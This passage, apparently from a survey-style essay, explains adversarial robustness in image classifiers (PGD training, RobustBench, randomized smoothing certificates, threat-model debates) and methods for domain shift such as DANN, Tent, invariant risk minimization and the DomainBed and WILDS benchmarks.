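Random noise of the same size is almost harmless. If each input moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the standard deviation of the change in the score is only 0.017. The attack changes the score by about 55 times that amount (the square root of 3,072) because it chooses every sign so that the contributions add up. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) reports the same contrast in deep networks. Random noise needs a very large variance to change a typical network's answer, but for virtually any input, a tiny step in the right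 direction is enough.

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around typical inputs. In a deep network, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input takes the place of the linear model's $w$. Researchers have since offered other explanations, such as reliance on patterns that predict the label well but are easy to disturb, and have not agreed on one. The linear case is still a useful guide to attack and defence.

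### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ with the smallest average loss. Adversarial training lets an attacker alter each example first:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\right].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the developer solves the outer minimisation by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change. Mądry and colleagues trace such formulas to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on them in the 1930s and 1940s. They value this formula because it aims at a guarantee. If the worst-case loss for an input is small, no allowed change to that input fools the network, even one from an attack nobody has invented yet.

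For the linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst-case margin is the ordinary margin minus $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$, so the training procedure penalizes the sum of absolute weights. A classifier with weights of 0.05 on 300 inputs and zero on the others would have a sum of 15. The attacker could then move its score by at most 0.47, so a margin of 0.9 would stay positive. But the classifier would also lose whatever weak evidence the other 2,772 inputs hold, which suggests one reason robust networks tend to be less accurate on unaltered images.

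In a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The procedure has a few steps:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back into the budget, which for the maximum norm means clipping any value that has strayed too far from the original.
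4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x \, \ell(f_\theta(x^{t}), y)\right)\right),$$

where $\Pi$ is the projection. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on a scale from 0 to 255. A pixel value of 100 may therefore end anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 95 and the gradient stays positive, it climbs to 107 in six steps, and the seventh would take it to 109, which the projection cuts to 108. The network then trains on the altered image with the original label.

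Since PGD follows gradients, it could get stuck at a poor local maximum and make the network look safer than it is. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that withstands PGD would withstand all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist.

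Single-step attacks could not replace PGD in training, because networks trained on examples from one large gradient step overfitted to them and had no robustness to PGD. Network size also mattered. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although the same networks could learn to classify unaltered images.

Their wide CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, a result they called significant but "still far from satisfactory". On MNIST, a simpler set of handwritten digits, with a much larger perturbation limit of 0.3, accuracy was 98.8% on unaltered images and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried.

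More data does not necessarily close the gap between robustness on training images and on new ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) studies families of predictors with finite VC dimension, a measure of how many labelling patterns a family can fit. Given sufficient data, minimising the ordinary training loss over such a family is enough to generalise, but it may not be enough when there is an adversary. For some of these families, every learner that has to pick its predictor from the family can fail, while a learner that may go outside the family, for instance by taking a vote among several members, succeeds. The theorem does not show that deep networks are such a case, but it does mean that collecting enough examples does not guarantee, in general, that min-max training will work.

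### Attacks give upper bounds

The MNIST experiment shows how much a robustness figure depends on the attacker's effort. The same network had 93.2% accuracy against PGD with 40 steps and one start, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Each figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lowest is the most informative.

It is easy to overrate a defence, because its inventors usually choose the attack that tests it. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues set up a public leaderboard that tests every defence with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, some of which use gradients and some only the network's outputs. They generally exclude defences that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop for each input, arguing that such designs often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They also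 accept results from adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence, and rank each network by the lowest accuracy under attack that anyone has obtained.

Several entries on RobustBench have dropped as a result. A network with an unusual activation function, k-Winners-Take-All, had 18.50% accuracy under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a longer attack that included 30 restarts of a random search. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to a finished network, seemed to raise the leading CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that accounted for the added operation lowered this to 73.10%, slightly below the model without it. A defence that attaches a block based on differential equations had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples computed on the underlying model also worked on the defended version and lowered its accuracy to 64.20%, below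 the underlying model's own 66.56%.

Networks defended only by adversarial training have held up better. The leaderboard's copy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model scores 44.04%, less than two points below the figure they reported with PGD in 2017. Their conjecture about gradient attacks seems to hold for that network, at least against the attacks tried since.

### Certificates give lower bounds

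A certificate replaces the search for a successful attack with a proof that none exists within the budget. The best-known method for large networks is randomized smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a tight guarantee in 2019. Take any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, that adds random noise to the input many times and returns the answer $f$ gives most often:

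$$g(x) = \arg\max_k \; \Pr\left[f(x+\eta) = k\right], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Let $p$ be the probability of the top class under this noise, and suppose $p$ is above one half. Then $g$ returns the same answer for every input within a Euclidean distance of

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16.

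The proof considers the worst classifier compatible with what one knows. Among all functions that answer "cat" on 99% of the noisy copies of $x$, it asks which one loses the most "cat" answers when $x$ moves by a distance $r$. The worst is a function with a flat boundary at right angles to the move. For that function, the probability of "cat" after the move is

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

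The worst-case value is still 0.91 at $r = 0.5$ and falls to 0.5 at $r = 1.16$. Any real network does at least this well. The argument doesn't depend on the internals of $f$, so it works for networks far too large to analyse layer by layer.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly, so one estimates it by running the network on many noisy copies and uses a cautious lower bound. If all of 100,000 copies come back as "cat", one can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 1.91 for $\sigma = 0.5$. The radius is limited even when the results are unanimous, and finding it takes 100,000 runs for one photograph. If the vote is too close, the procedure abstains. Raising $\sigma$ would extend the radius for a given $p$, but noise with a standard deviation of half the pixel range already hides much of the picture, so $p$ tends to fall as $\sigma$ rises.

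The choice of norm also affects what a certificate covers. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 inputs has a Euclidean length of 1.74, so a radius of 1.16 does not cover the attack on the linear classifier, though it does cover every change of up to about 5/255 per input. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 inputs, the same radius covers less than 1/255 per input. A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can have one too.

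One network on RobustBench has both a lower and an upper bound on its robust accuracy. Its developers proved a lower bound of 32.24% by computing limits on the network's values layer by layer, a different technique from smoothing. AutoAttack gives an upper bound of 32.64%. The two bounds leave only about 40 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images undecided. But this network classifies just 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The leading model classifies 93.68% of them correctly and 73.71% under attack, though no proof guarantees the second figure. A future attack would have to lower that figure by more than 41 points to make the leading model less robust than the certified network. That is far more than any of the corrections above, although corrections to other defences are weak evidence about what an attack on this one might achieve.

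### Where robustness stands

The table below shows the highest entries on the leaderboard's lists in spring 2026. "Clean" accuracy is measured on unaltered images, and the last column is an upper bound.

| Images | Norm | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Maximum | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
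| ImageNet | Maximum | 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Ordinary networks score zero under these attacks. The standard CIFAR-10 model on the list has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00%, and a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet goes from 76.52% to 0.00%, so adversarial training clearly improves robustness. The best ImageNet model has a higher clean accuracy than that ResNet-50, but it is a much larger network of a newer type, so the comparison does not show that robustness comes without a loss of clean accuracy. The last column also does not show that ImageNet is easier to defend than CIFAR-100, because the perturbation allowed on ImageNet is half as large.

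The leading CIFAR-10 model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who asked whether the remaining gap would close with more computing power. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images of varying quality, and fitted the loss on test images with a formula of the kind used for language models:

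$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are parameters to estimate, two of which ($B$ and $E$) can vary with image quality. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but the last term, $E$, does not.

They concluded from the fit that earlier record-holders had used their computing budgets inefficiently. By dividing the same budget better between network and data, they beat the previous record by about one point, and with a larger budget they beat it by about three. The fit also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which they estimated would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. Their own largest run used a little over $10^{21}$ operations.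 An extrapolation across almost nine orders of magnitude is hardly a forecast, and this one assumes that the training method stays the same, but it makes closing the gap by scaling up that method implausible.

Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human performance on the attacked test set would be only about 90%. The attack had changed about one image in ten so much that its original label no longer fitted, so a network that answered as people do would be marked wrong on those images. The study was small, but if its estimate is about right, roughly 16 of the 26 points missing from the leading network's score are real failures, and the other 10 are lost on images with the wrong label.

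Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation of the real failures. They estimate how many independent directions there are in the set of images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They sample this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network is confident. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the set for a class has about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, while real photographs of a class have about 10 or 20, depending on the measure. If the "cat" set fills nearly the whole space of images, every photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

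Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, as the account predicts, but even the most robust networks had sets whose dimensions were far from those of real photographs. Training on a vast range of captioned pictures does not help either. In CLIP, the set for a meaningful caption was as large as the set for random letters.

There are two reasons not to read too much into this. First, random noise already varies in all 3,072 directions, so if a network needs only slight changes to become confident, the samples will keep almost all of that variation. In that case, the measured dimension may partly restate how easily the network is fooled. Second, in the simplified model that Salvatore and colleagues use to link dimension to distance, a random point still lies about 7 units from a set that extends in every direction. That is much nearer than the 22 units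 for a low-dimensional set, but the budget of 8/255 allows a move of only 1.74, so the model explains why the distance shrinks but not why it shrinks so far.

### Is a small change the right threat?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected that almost no real attacker keeps to imperceptible changes. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. A spammer has no original message to stay close to, and can write whatever gets through the filter and still sells the product. The limit makes sense only if the attacker must start from a particular input and someone would notice a visible change. Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case of this among the security scenarios that researchers had used to motivate work on adversarial examples.

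Their objection matters in practice because training a network to resist small changes lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. An attacker who may submit any photograph of a cat can try one after another until the network errs. Adversarial training makes this attack easier, since by Mądry and colleagues' figures an ordinary network misclassifies about 48 of every 1,000 test images and the adversarially trained one misclassifies 127.

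The set of allowed changes also fits its own principle badly. It is too narrow, because moving a picture sideways by one pixel leaves the label intact but can alter many values by far more than 8/255. Small stickers on a traffic sign, an attack that Montasser mentions, also change a few pixels a lot. The set is also too wide, since the study with human viewers found that it contains changes that alter the label. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list other ways to measure distance, including metrics based on human perception. The maximum norm persists partly because projecting onto it takes one clipping operation and everyone can agree on what the budget means.

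Mądry and colleagues called robustness against well-defined attackers a "stepping stone" and never claimed that the norm captures everything an attacker might do. The usual reply to Gilmer and colleagues builds on this idea, arguing that a defence that fails against the simplest attacker will fail against a stronger one. This must be true when the stronger attacker can do everything the simple one can. If $\mathcal{S}$ is contained in a larger set $\mathcal{S}'$, the worst change in $\mathcal{S}'$ is at least as bad as the worst in $\mathcal{S}$, so robust accuracy cannot be higher. For example, someone who uploads a file to a content filter can set every pixel, and may also crop, rotate or redraw the picture. If the filter's robust accuracy is zero at 8/255, it is also zero against this attacker.

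The reply is weaker for attackers whose abilities are different from those assumed in the standard test, rather than greater. A person putting a sticker on a traffic sign cannot adjust each of the camera's pixel values by 3%. A network could in principle fail the standard test and still withstand every sticker, in which case its developer would learn little from the leaderboard.

Success on small changes also doesn't guarantee success on larger ones, so that has to be tested empirically. The evidence is modestly encouraging for related kinds of change. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained only against changes bounded in the maximum norm, also resisted many changes bounded in the Euclidean norm. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, found that modest adjustments to a network's first layers and training scheme improved robustness in the maximum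 norm, and even more in norms that the training had not covered. These are all still small changes to a given image, so a developer who expects stickers or redrawn pictures would have to test against those directly.

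## The case for predicting well in the new domain

A drawing of a cat differs from any photograph by far more than the small perturbations allowed in adversarial attacks, so a network can withstand all such perturbations and still misclassify the drawing. Researchers in domain generalization and domain adaptation argue that when a shift leaves the correct answer unchanged, as the shift from photographs to drawings does, a system that only flags the input has failed.

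Suppose a hospital buys a program that finds tumours in images of tissue, and the developers trained it on images from other hospitals. If the new hospital's stains and scanners make its images look different, an out-of-distribution detector may reject all of them. The rejections would be correct, since the images are unfamiliar, but the pathologists would have as much work as before. Collecting more training data is only a partial remedy. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) note in *WILDS*, a benchmark of distribution shifts from real applications, that developers often cannot gather data from every domain of interest, where a domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital or one style of drawing.

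Even if a wrong diagnosis is worse than none, as someone who favours rejection might argue, answering every image is, by Chow's reasoning, better than rejecting every image if the error rate in the new hospital is below the rejection penalty $c$. But nobody knows that error rate without labelled images from the hospital.

### Four aims compared

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes learning problems by the data each allows. The table does the same for the four aims and adds the conditions at test time.

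| Aim | Data for training | Classes at test time | Shift at test time | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | Labelled ID data, sometimes with auxiliary outliers | New ones appear | Typical: inputs from other datasets | New inputs get lower familiarity scores than ID inputs |
| Adversarial robustness | Labelled ID data, which the developer alters by simulated attack | Same | Worst case within the budget | The answer is correct at every point within the budget |
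| Domain generalization | Labelled data from one or more source domains | Same | Typical: ordinary inputs from an unseen domain | High accuracy in the unseen domain |
| Domain adaptation | Labelled source data and, usually, unlabelled target data | Same | Typical: ordinary inputs from the target domain | High accuracy in the target domain |

Adversarial robustness and domain generalization have similar entries in the third column, and *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats both as covariate shift. They differ in where the test inputs come from. A set of drawings exists before anyone trains a network and can be used to test every network, while adversarial examples usually have to be made for each model. Accuracy on a random sample of drawings therefore estimates how a network will do on similar drawings, but accuracy under attack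 is only an upper bound on its accuracy against the strongest possible attack.

### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved what has become the standard result on when training in one domain carries over to another. Let $S$ be the source domain, $T$ the target domain, and $\mathcal{H}$ the family of classifiers that training can choose from. For every classifier $h$ in the family, the target error $\epsilon_T(h)$ satisfies

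$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The first term, $\epsilon_S(h)$, is the source error, which ordinary training reduces. The second is half of a divergence between the domains:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) = \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \left| \Pr_{x \sim S}\left[h(x) \ne h'(x)\right] - \Pr_{x \sim T}\left[h(x) \ne h'(x)\right] \right|.$$

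This term is the largest change between the domains in how often two classifiers disagree. If two cat-dog classifiers disagree on 2% of photographs and 12% of drawings, and no other pair's disagreement rate changes more, the term is 0.10. It depends only on the classifiers' answers, so one can estimate it from unlabelled data.

The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $\epsilon_S(h) + \epsilon_T(h)$ that any single classifier in the family achieves. If the best joint classifier errs on 1% of photographs and 3% of drawings, $\lambda$ is 0.04. With a source error of 0.05, the target error is then at most $0.05 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.19$.

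The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier, $h^*$. In the target domain, $h$ can err only where $h^*$ errs or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in the target domain exceeds their rate in the source domain by at most half the divergence. In the source domain, they can disagree only where at least one of them errs. Adding the error rates and half the divergence gives the bound.

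In practice, the bound is more useful for identifying what matters than for predicting an error rate. Estimating the divergence from a finite sample requires a correction. For a linear classifier on 1,000 features, with a million unlabelled inputs from each domain, the correction that Ben-David and colleagues derive is about 0.68 at 95% confidence, which is large because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Measuring $\lambda$ also requires labels from the target domain, which the developer lacks. Ben-David and colleagues assume that $\lambda$ is small, and say that if even the best joint classifier performs badly, one cannot expect to learn a good target classifier from source data.

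New classes break this assumption. The theorem covers two labels, so suppose these are cat and dog, and 30% of the inputs in the target domain are aeroplanes. Every cat-dog classifier, including $h^*$, misclassifies all the aeroplanes, so $\lambda$ and the bound are both at least 0.30. The unlabelled data may not reveal the problem, because two cat-dog classifiers could disagree about aeroplanes as rarely as they do about photographs of cats. A developer might measure a source error of 0.05 and a value of 0.02 for half the divergence, assume that $\lambda$ is negligible, and expect at most 7% errors when the true rate is over 30%.

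### Domain-adversarial training

The bound suggests keeping the source error low while bringing the domains closer together. Developers cannot change the inputs, but they can change the features that the network computes from them. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, train a network to produce features that do not reveal which domain an input came from. Their network, DANN, has the usual feature extractor and label predictor, plus a domain classifier that guesses from the features whether an image belongs to the source or the target. Training repeats four steps:

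1. Take a batch of images, half of them labelled source images and half unlabelled target images.
2. Compute the features of every image, predict labels for the source images, and guess the domain of all the images.
3. Adjust the label predictor to reduce its errors on labels, and the domain classifier to reduce its errors on domains.
4. Adjust the feature extractor so that the label predictor does better and the domain classifier does worse.

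In the fourth step, the extractor's weights $\theta_f$ change according to

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{label}}}{\partial \theta_f} - \gamma\, \frac{\partial L_{\text{domain}}}{\partial \theta_f}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the step size and $\gamma$ sets how much the domains matter relative to the labels. With a plus sign inside the brackets, the extractor would learn features that make the domains easier to distinguish. Ganin and colleagues get the minus sign from a "gradient reversal layer", which leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. Once training ends, the domain classifier has no further use.

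"Adversarial" here means that the extractor is trained against the domain classifier. The procedure involves no attacker and does not train the network to withstand one.

DANN worked well on some pairs of domains. Ganin and colleagues trained a network on MNIST digits and tested it on digits blended with patches of colour photographs, where it classified 52.3% correctly. DANN raised this to 76.7%, a little over half of the way to the 96.0% achieved by a network trained on labelled blended digits. From computer-generated numbers to photographs of house numbers, DANN raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, compared with 92.2% for a network trained on labelled photographs. The gains were much smaller for classifying product reviews as positive or negative, averaging only 0.2 percentage points over the same network without the domain term across twelve pairs of product categories.

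The direction of adaptation also matters. Adapting from house numbers to MNIST raised accuracy from 54.9% to 73.9%, but adapting in the other direction failed. Ganin and colleagues suggest that house numbers are more diverse, so a network trained on them learns more general features.

Features that hide the domain perfectly can still lead to wrong predictions in the new domain. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, point out that one class in the first domain may end up with the same features as the other class in the second. Suppose that drawn dogs have the same features as photographed cats, and drawn cats the same features as photographed dogs. If both classes are equally common, no classifier can tell the domains apart from these features, but a label predictor that is right about every photograph is wrong about every drawing.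 The first two terms of the bound are then zero and $\lambda$ is 1, because any classifier using these features is wrong about one domain wherever it is right about the other. DANN reduces only the terms that one can measure without target labels, and doing so may increase $\lambda$, which it cannot measure.

New classes make this more likely. If 30% of the target images are aeroplanes and the source has none, the feature distributions can match across domains only if the aeroplanes' features land among those of cats and dogs. As alignment improves, a detector that relies on those features has less information for separating aeroplanes from the known classes.

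### Adapting after deployment

A hospital that buys a finished classifier may not have the training images that DANN needs. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, adapt a network using only its own weights and the unlabelled inputs that arrive in use, an approach called fully test-time adaptation. Their method, Tent, relies on the entropy of a prediction,

$$H(x) = -\sum_k p(k \mid x) \log p(k \mid x),$$

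which is zero when the network assigns all the probability to one class and largest when it spreads the probability evenly.

For each batch of inputs, Tent recomputes the means and spreads that the network uses to normalise its features, replacing the values from training. The network then makes its predictions, and Tent takes a gradient step that lowers their average entropy. This step changes only the numbers that scale and shift the normalised features, which are less than 1% of the network's parameters. By default, the change takes effect from the next batch.

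Tent minimises entropy because confident predictions tend to be correct more often, even on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 images severely corrupted with noise, blur or simulated weather, the unadapted network had an error rate of 40.8%. Recomputing the normalisation lowered it to 17.3%, and Tent lowered it to 14.3%. Most of the improvement came from the normalisation, which does not require the network's guesses to be right. On a corrupted version of ImageNet, entropy minimisation helped more, lowering the error rate from 49.9% with normalisation alone to 44.0%. The best training-time method in the comparison had an error rate of 47.4%.

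Entropy minimisation can also make a bad network worse. A network trained on MNIST misclassified 71.3% of house numbers, and 79.8% after adaptation with Tent, which minimises entropy. Entropy depends only on how confident the predictions are, so if most of them are wrong, minimising it may entrench the mistakes. A method that used the MNIST data during adaptation misclassified 38.7% of the house numbers.

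The same objective can make the network more confident about an input that belongs to no class. Suppose the cat-dog classifier gives an aeroplane a probability of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", with an entropy of 0.67. Tent can lower the entropy to 0.20 by moving the probabilities to 0.95 and 0.05. The high entropy was the only sign that something was wrong, and adaptation removes it. Outlier exposure does the opposite, training the network to spread probability evenly across the classes for such inputs. Because every input in a batch affects the same scale and shift parameters, adapting to many images of aeroplanes can also change how the network classifies cats.

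Later methods try to prevent this by choosing which inputs to learn from. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) reports that EATA, for example, adapts only to low-entropy inputs, after its developers found that high-entropy ones can hurt performance. This would exclude the aeroplane whose prediction has high entropy, but not one that the network already classifies as a dog with a probability of 0.98. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) mentions a few methods that maximise entropy instead, including AUTO, which updates the model on unknown samples. But a system must recognise unknown inputs before it can treat them differently, so it still needs OOD detection.

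### Learning what stays the same

In domain generalization, developers have to infer from the training domains alone which patterns will persist in a new one. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed doing this by finding features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain.

Formally, let $\Phi$ be the feature extractor, $w$ the classifier that uses its features, and $R^e$ the average loss in domain $e$. The training problem is

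$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } e.$$

An example that Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, take from the original work shows what the constraint does. A quantity $Y$ has a cause $X_1$ and an effect $X_2$. In a domain with noise level $E$,

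$$X_1 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, E^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal{N}(0, E^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal{N}(0, 1).$$

The effect is like the surgical ink in the skin-lesion images, which doctors drew because of their diagnosis. It predicts $Y$ well in training, but its relation to $Y$ varies between domains. The best predictor from both variables is

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X_1 + E^2 X_2}{1 + E^2}.$$

The best predictor from both variables weights each by 0.5 at $E = 1$, but at $E = 2$ it gives 0.2 to the cause and 0.8 to the effect. The best predictor from the cause alone is $\hat{Y} = X_1$ in every domain. Invariant risk minimization therefore selects the cause, while ordinary training on the pooled data relies heavily on the effect.

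In the domain with $E = 2$, predicting from the cause alone instead of both variables raises the mean squared error from 0.8 to 4. Ignoring the effect helps only if the new domain disrupts the relation between $Y$ and its effect.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the exact problem is also generally infeasible to solve, because every candidate $\Phi$ requires finding the best classifier in each domain. Practitioners replace the constraint with a penalty. The main guarantee, that the predictor remains invariant in unseen domains, covers linear models and requires sufficiently diverse training domains.

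*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) presents the hypothesis that such penalties can hurt accuracy in both old and new domains by raising the training error. It proposes minimising the penalty only among solutions that already minimise the training error. In the example above, this would rule out the invariant predictor, because the only predictor that minimises the pooled training error uses the effect. The remedy makes more sense for deep networks, where many different solutions can fit familiar data equally well, as D'Amour and colleagues found.

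### What the benchmarks of 2020 found

By 2020 there were dozens of domain generalization methods, but researchers had tested them on different datasets, with different networks and tuning methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to compare them on equal terms. They ran nine algorithms on seven collections of images, training on all but one domain and testing on the one left out. They tried 20 random settings of each algorithm per test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

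Plain training, which only minimises the average loss over all the source domains, performed about as well as the other methods. The table gives accuracy in the unseen domain. CORAL matches the means and covariances of features across domains. The coloured digits are a version of MNIST in which colour predicts the label differently in each domain.

| Method | Average over seven collections | Coloured digits | Coloured digits, tuned on the test domain |
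|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |

No algorithm beat plain training by more than one point on average, under any of three ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz helped invent invariant risk minimization, so they had little reason to bias the comparison against it. They attribute plain training's strong result to a larger network, varied alterations of the training images, careful tuning and, for one dataset, more training data.

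The last column makes the result look less bad for invariant risk minimization. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings by accuracy in the test domain, the method beat plain training on the coloured digits by almost 12 points. The advantage disappeared when they chose settings using only source domains. The method could find a better predictor, but a developer could not tell from the source data which settings would produce it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider tuning on the test domain a valid way to compare methods, and they argue that a domain generalization algorithm is incomplete without its own rule for choosing settings.

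Galstyan and colleagues investigated why such failures happen. On the coloured digits, most methods made features similar across the training domains, but this similarity did not extend to the unseen domain. On tissue images from different hospitals, the methods made features more similar across all the domains, but the features became less informative for images from the unseen hospital. They conclude that domain-invariant features are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalization, and suggest keeping rich features and focusing on the classifier that uses them.

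Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also question some of the tasks, asking why anyone should expect a network that has seen only realistic photographs to classify cartoons when a developer could collect and label a few cartoons. WILDS answers this objection with shifts that developers cannot avoid so easily. Its ten datasets include tissue images from five hospitals, wildlife photographs from 323 camera traps, and satellite images from different years and regions. Models trained in the standard way did substantially worse out of distribution on every dataset, and the methods then available for handling such shifts did not close the gap.

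One of the clearest gaps in accuracy is between regions that were all in the training data. A network that classified land use from satellite images was correct on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. Koh and colleagues call this a subpopulation shift, in which the proportions of known domains change. They judge a network by its accuracy on its worst region.

These gaps in WILDS are evidence that natural shifts can cause large losses of accuracy and that the methods of the time did not prevent them. They do not show how often a change of domain reduces accuracy, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which accuracy dropped and left out others where the shift made little difference, including one on recognising objects from cars driving in different locations.

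### Large pretrained models

DomainBed and WILDS are out of date in one important respect, because many developers now start from a model such as CLIP. These models do far better on drawings and paintings than networks trained on ImageNet alone, but their training pictures come from the web and include drawings and paintings. A benchmark that counts those as an unseen domain may therefore be testing models on the kinds of images they were trained on. Yu and colleagues list leakage of test information through pretraining as an open problem in evaluating generalization.

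The problem existed on a smaller scale in DomainBed, whose larger networks had already trained on ImageNet photographs. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Networks given plain training classified 97.8% of the photographs correctly when that domain was left out of the PACS training data, compared with 78.0% of the cartoons and 79.1% of the sketches when those were left out. Photographs may also be easier to classify, but they were not really a new domain for networks that had trained on ImageNet.

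*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2025) tested how much of CLIP's success depends on such familiarity. Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues filtered a large web collection into one set of only natural images and another of only renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and trained CLIP models on each. Training examples in the same style as the test images explained a significant portion of the models' performance. The researchers conclude that training on web-scale data creates an illusion of generalizing to new domains, while the difficulties of the ImageNet era remain.

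In *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, also from 2025, Piotr Teterwak and colleagues asked whether newer methods for adapting pretrained models to a task were better than older ones or just started from better models. They split the DomainBed test images by how closely the pretrained model already matched each image with the name of its class. Recent methods excelled on the well-matched images, but every method they tested struggled on the rest. These results suggest that much of the progress on the benchmark came from pretraining. However, the split does not isolate the effect of novelty, because some of the poorly matched images are probably hard for other reasons, such as an ambiguous subject.

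A developer who needs to classify drawings has little reason to care whether a model generalizes to them or has seen millions of them. The difference matters to the hospital with its own stains and scanner, because a web collection may contain few images like the hospital's. In that case, high accuracy on paintings is weak evidence of how well the model will perform on the hospital's images.

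## Can a network recognise a new kind of input from its training data alone?

A cat-dog classifier has no correct label for an aeroplane, even if it generalizes well to drawings or images from new cameras. To reject the aeroplane, the system needs an estimate of $q(x)$, the probability that none of its labels is right. Li and colleagues doubt that training on known classes can provide this estimate, and they argue that a better score will not change that.

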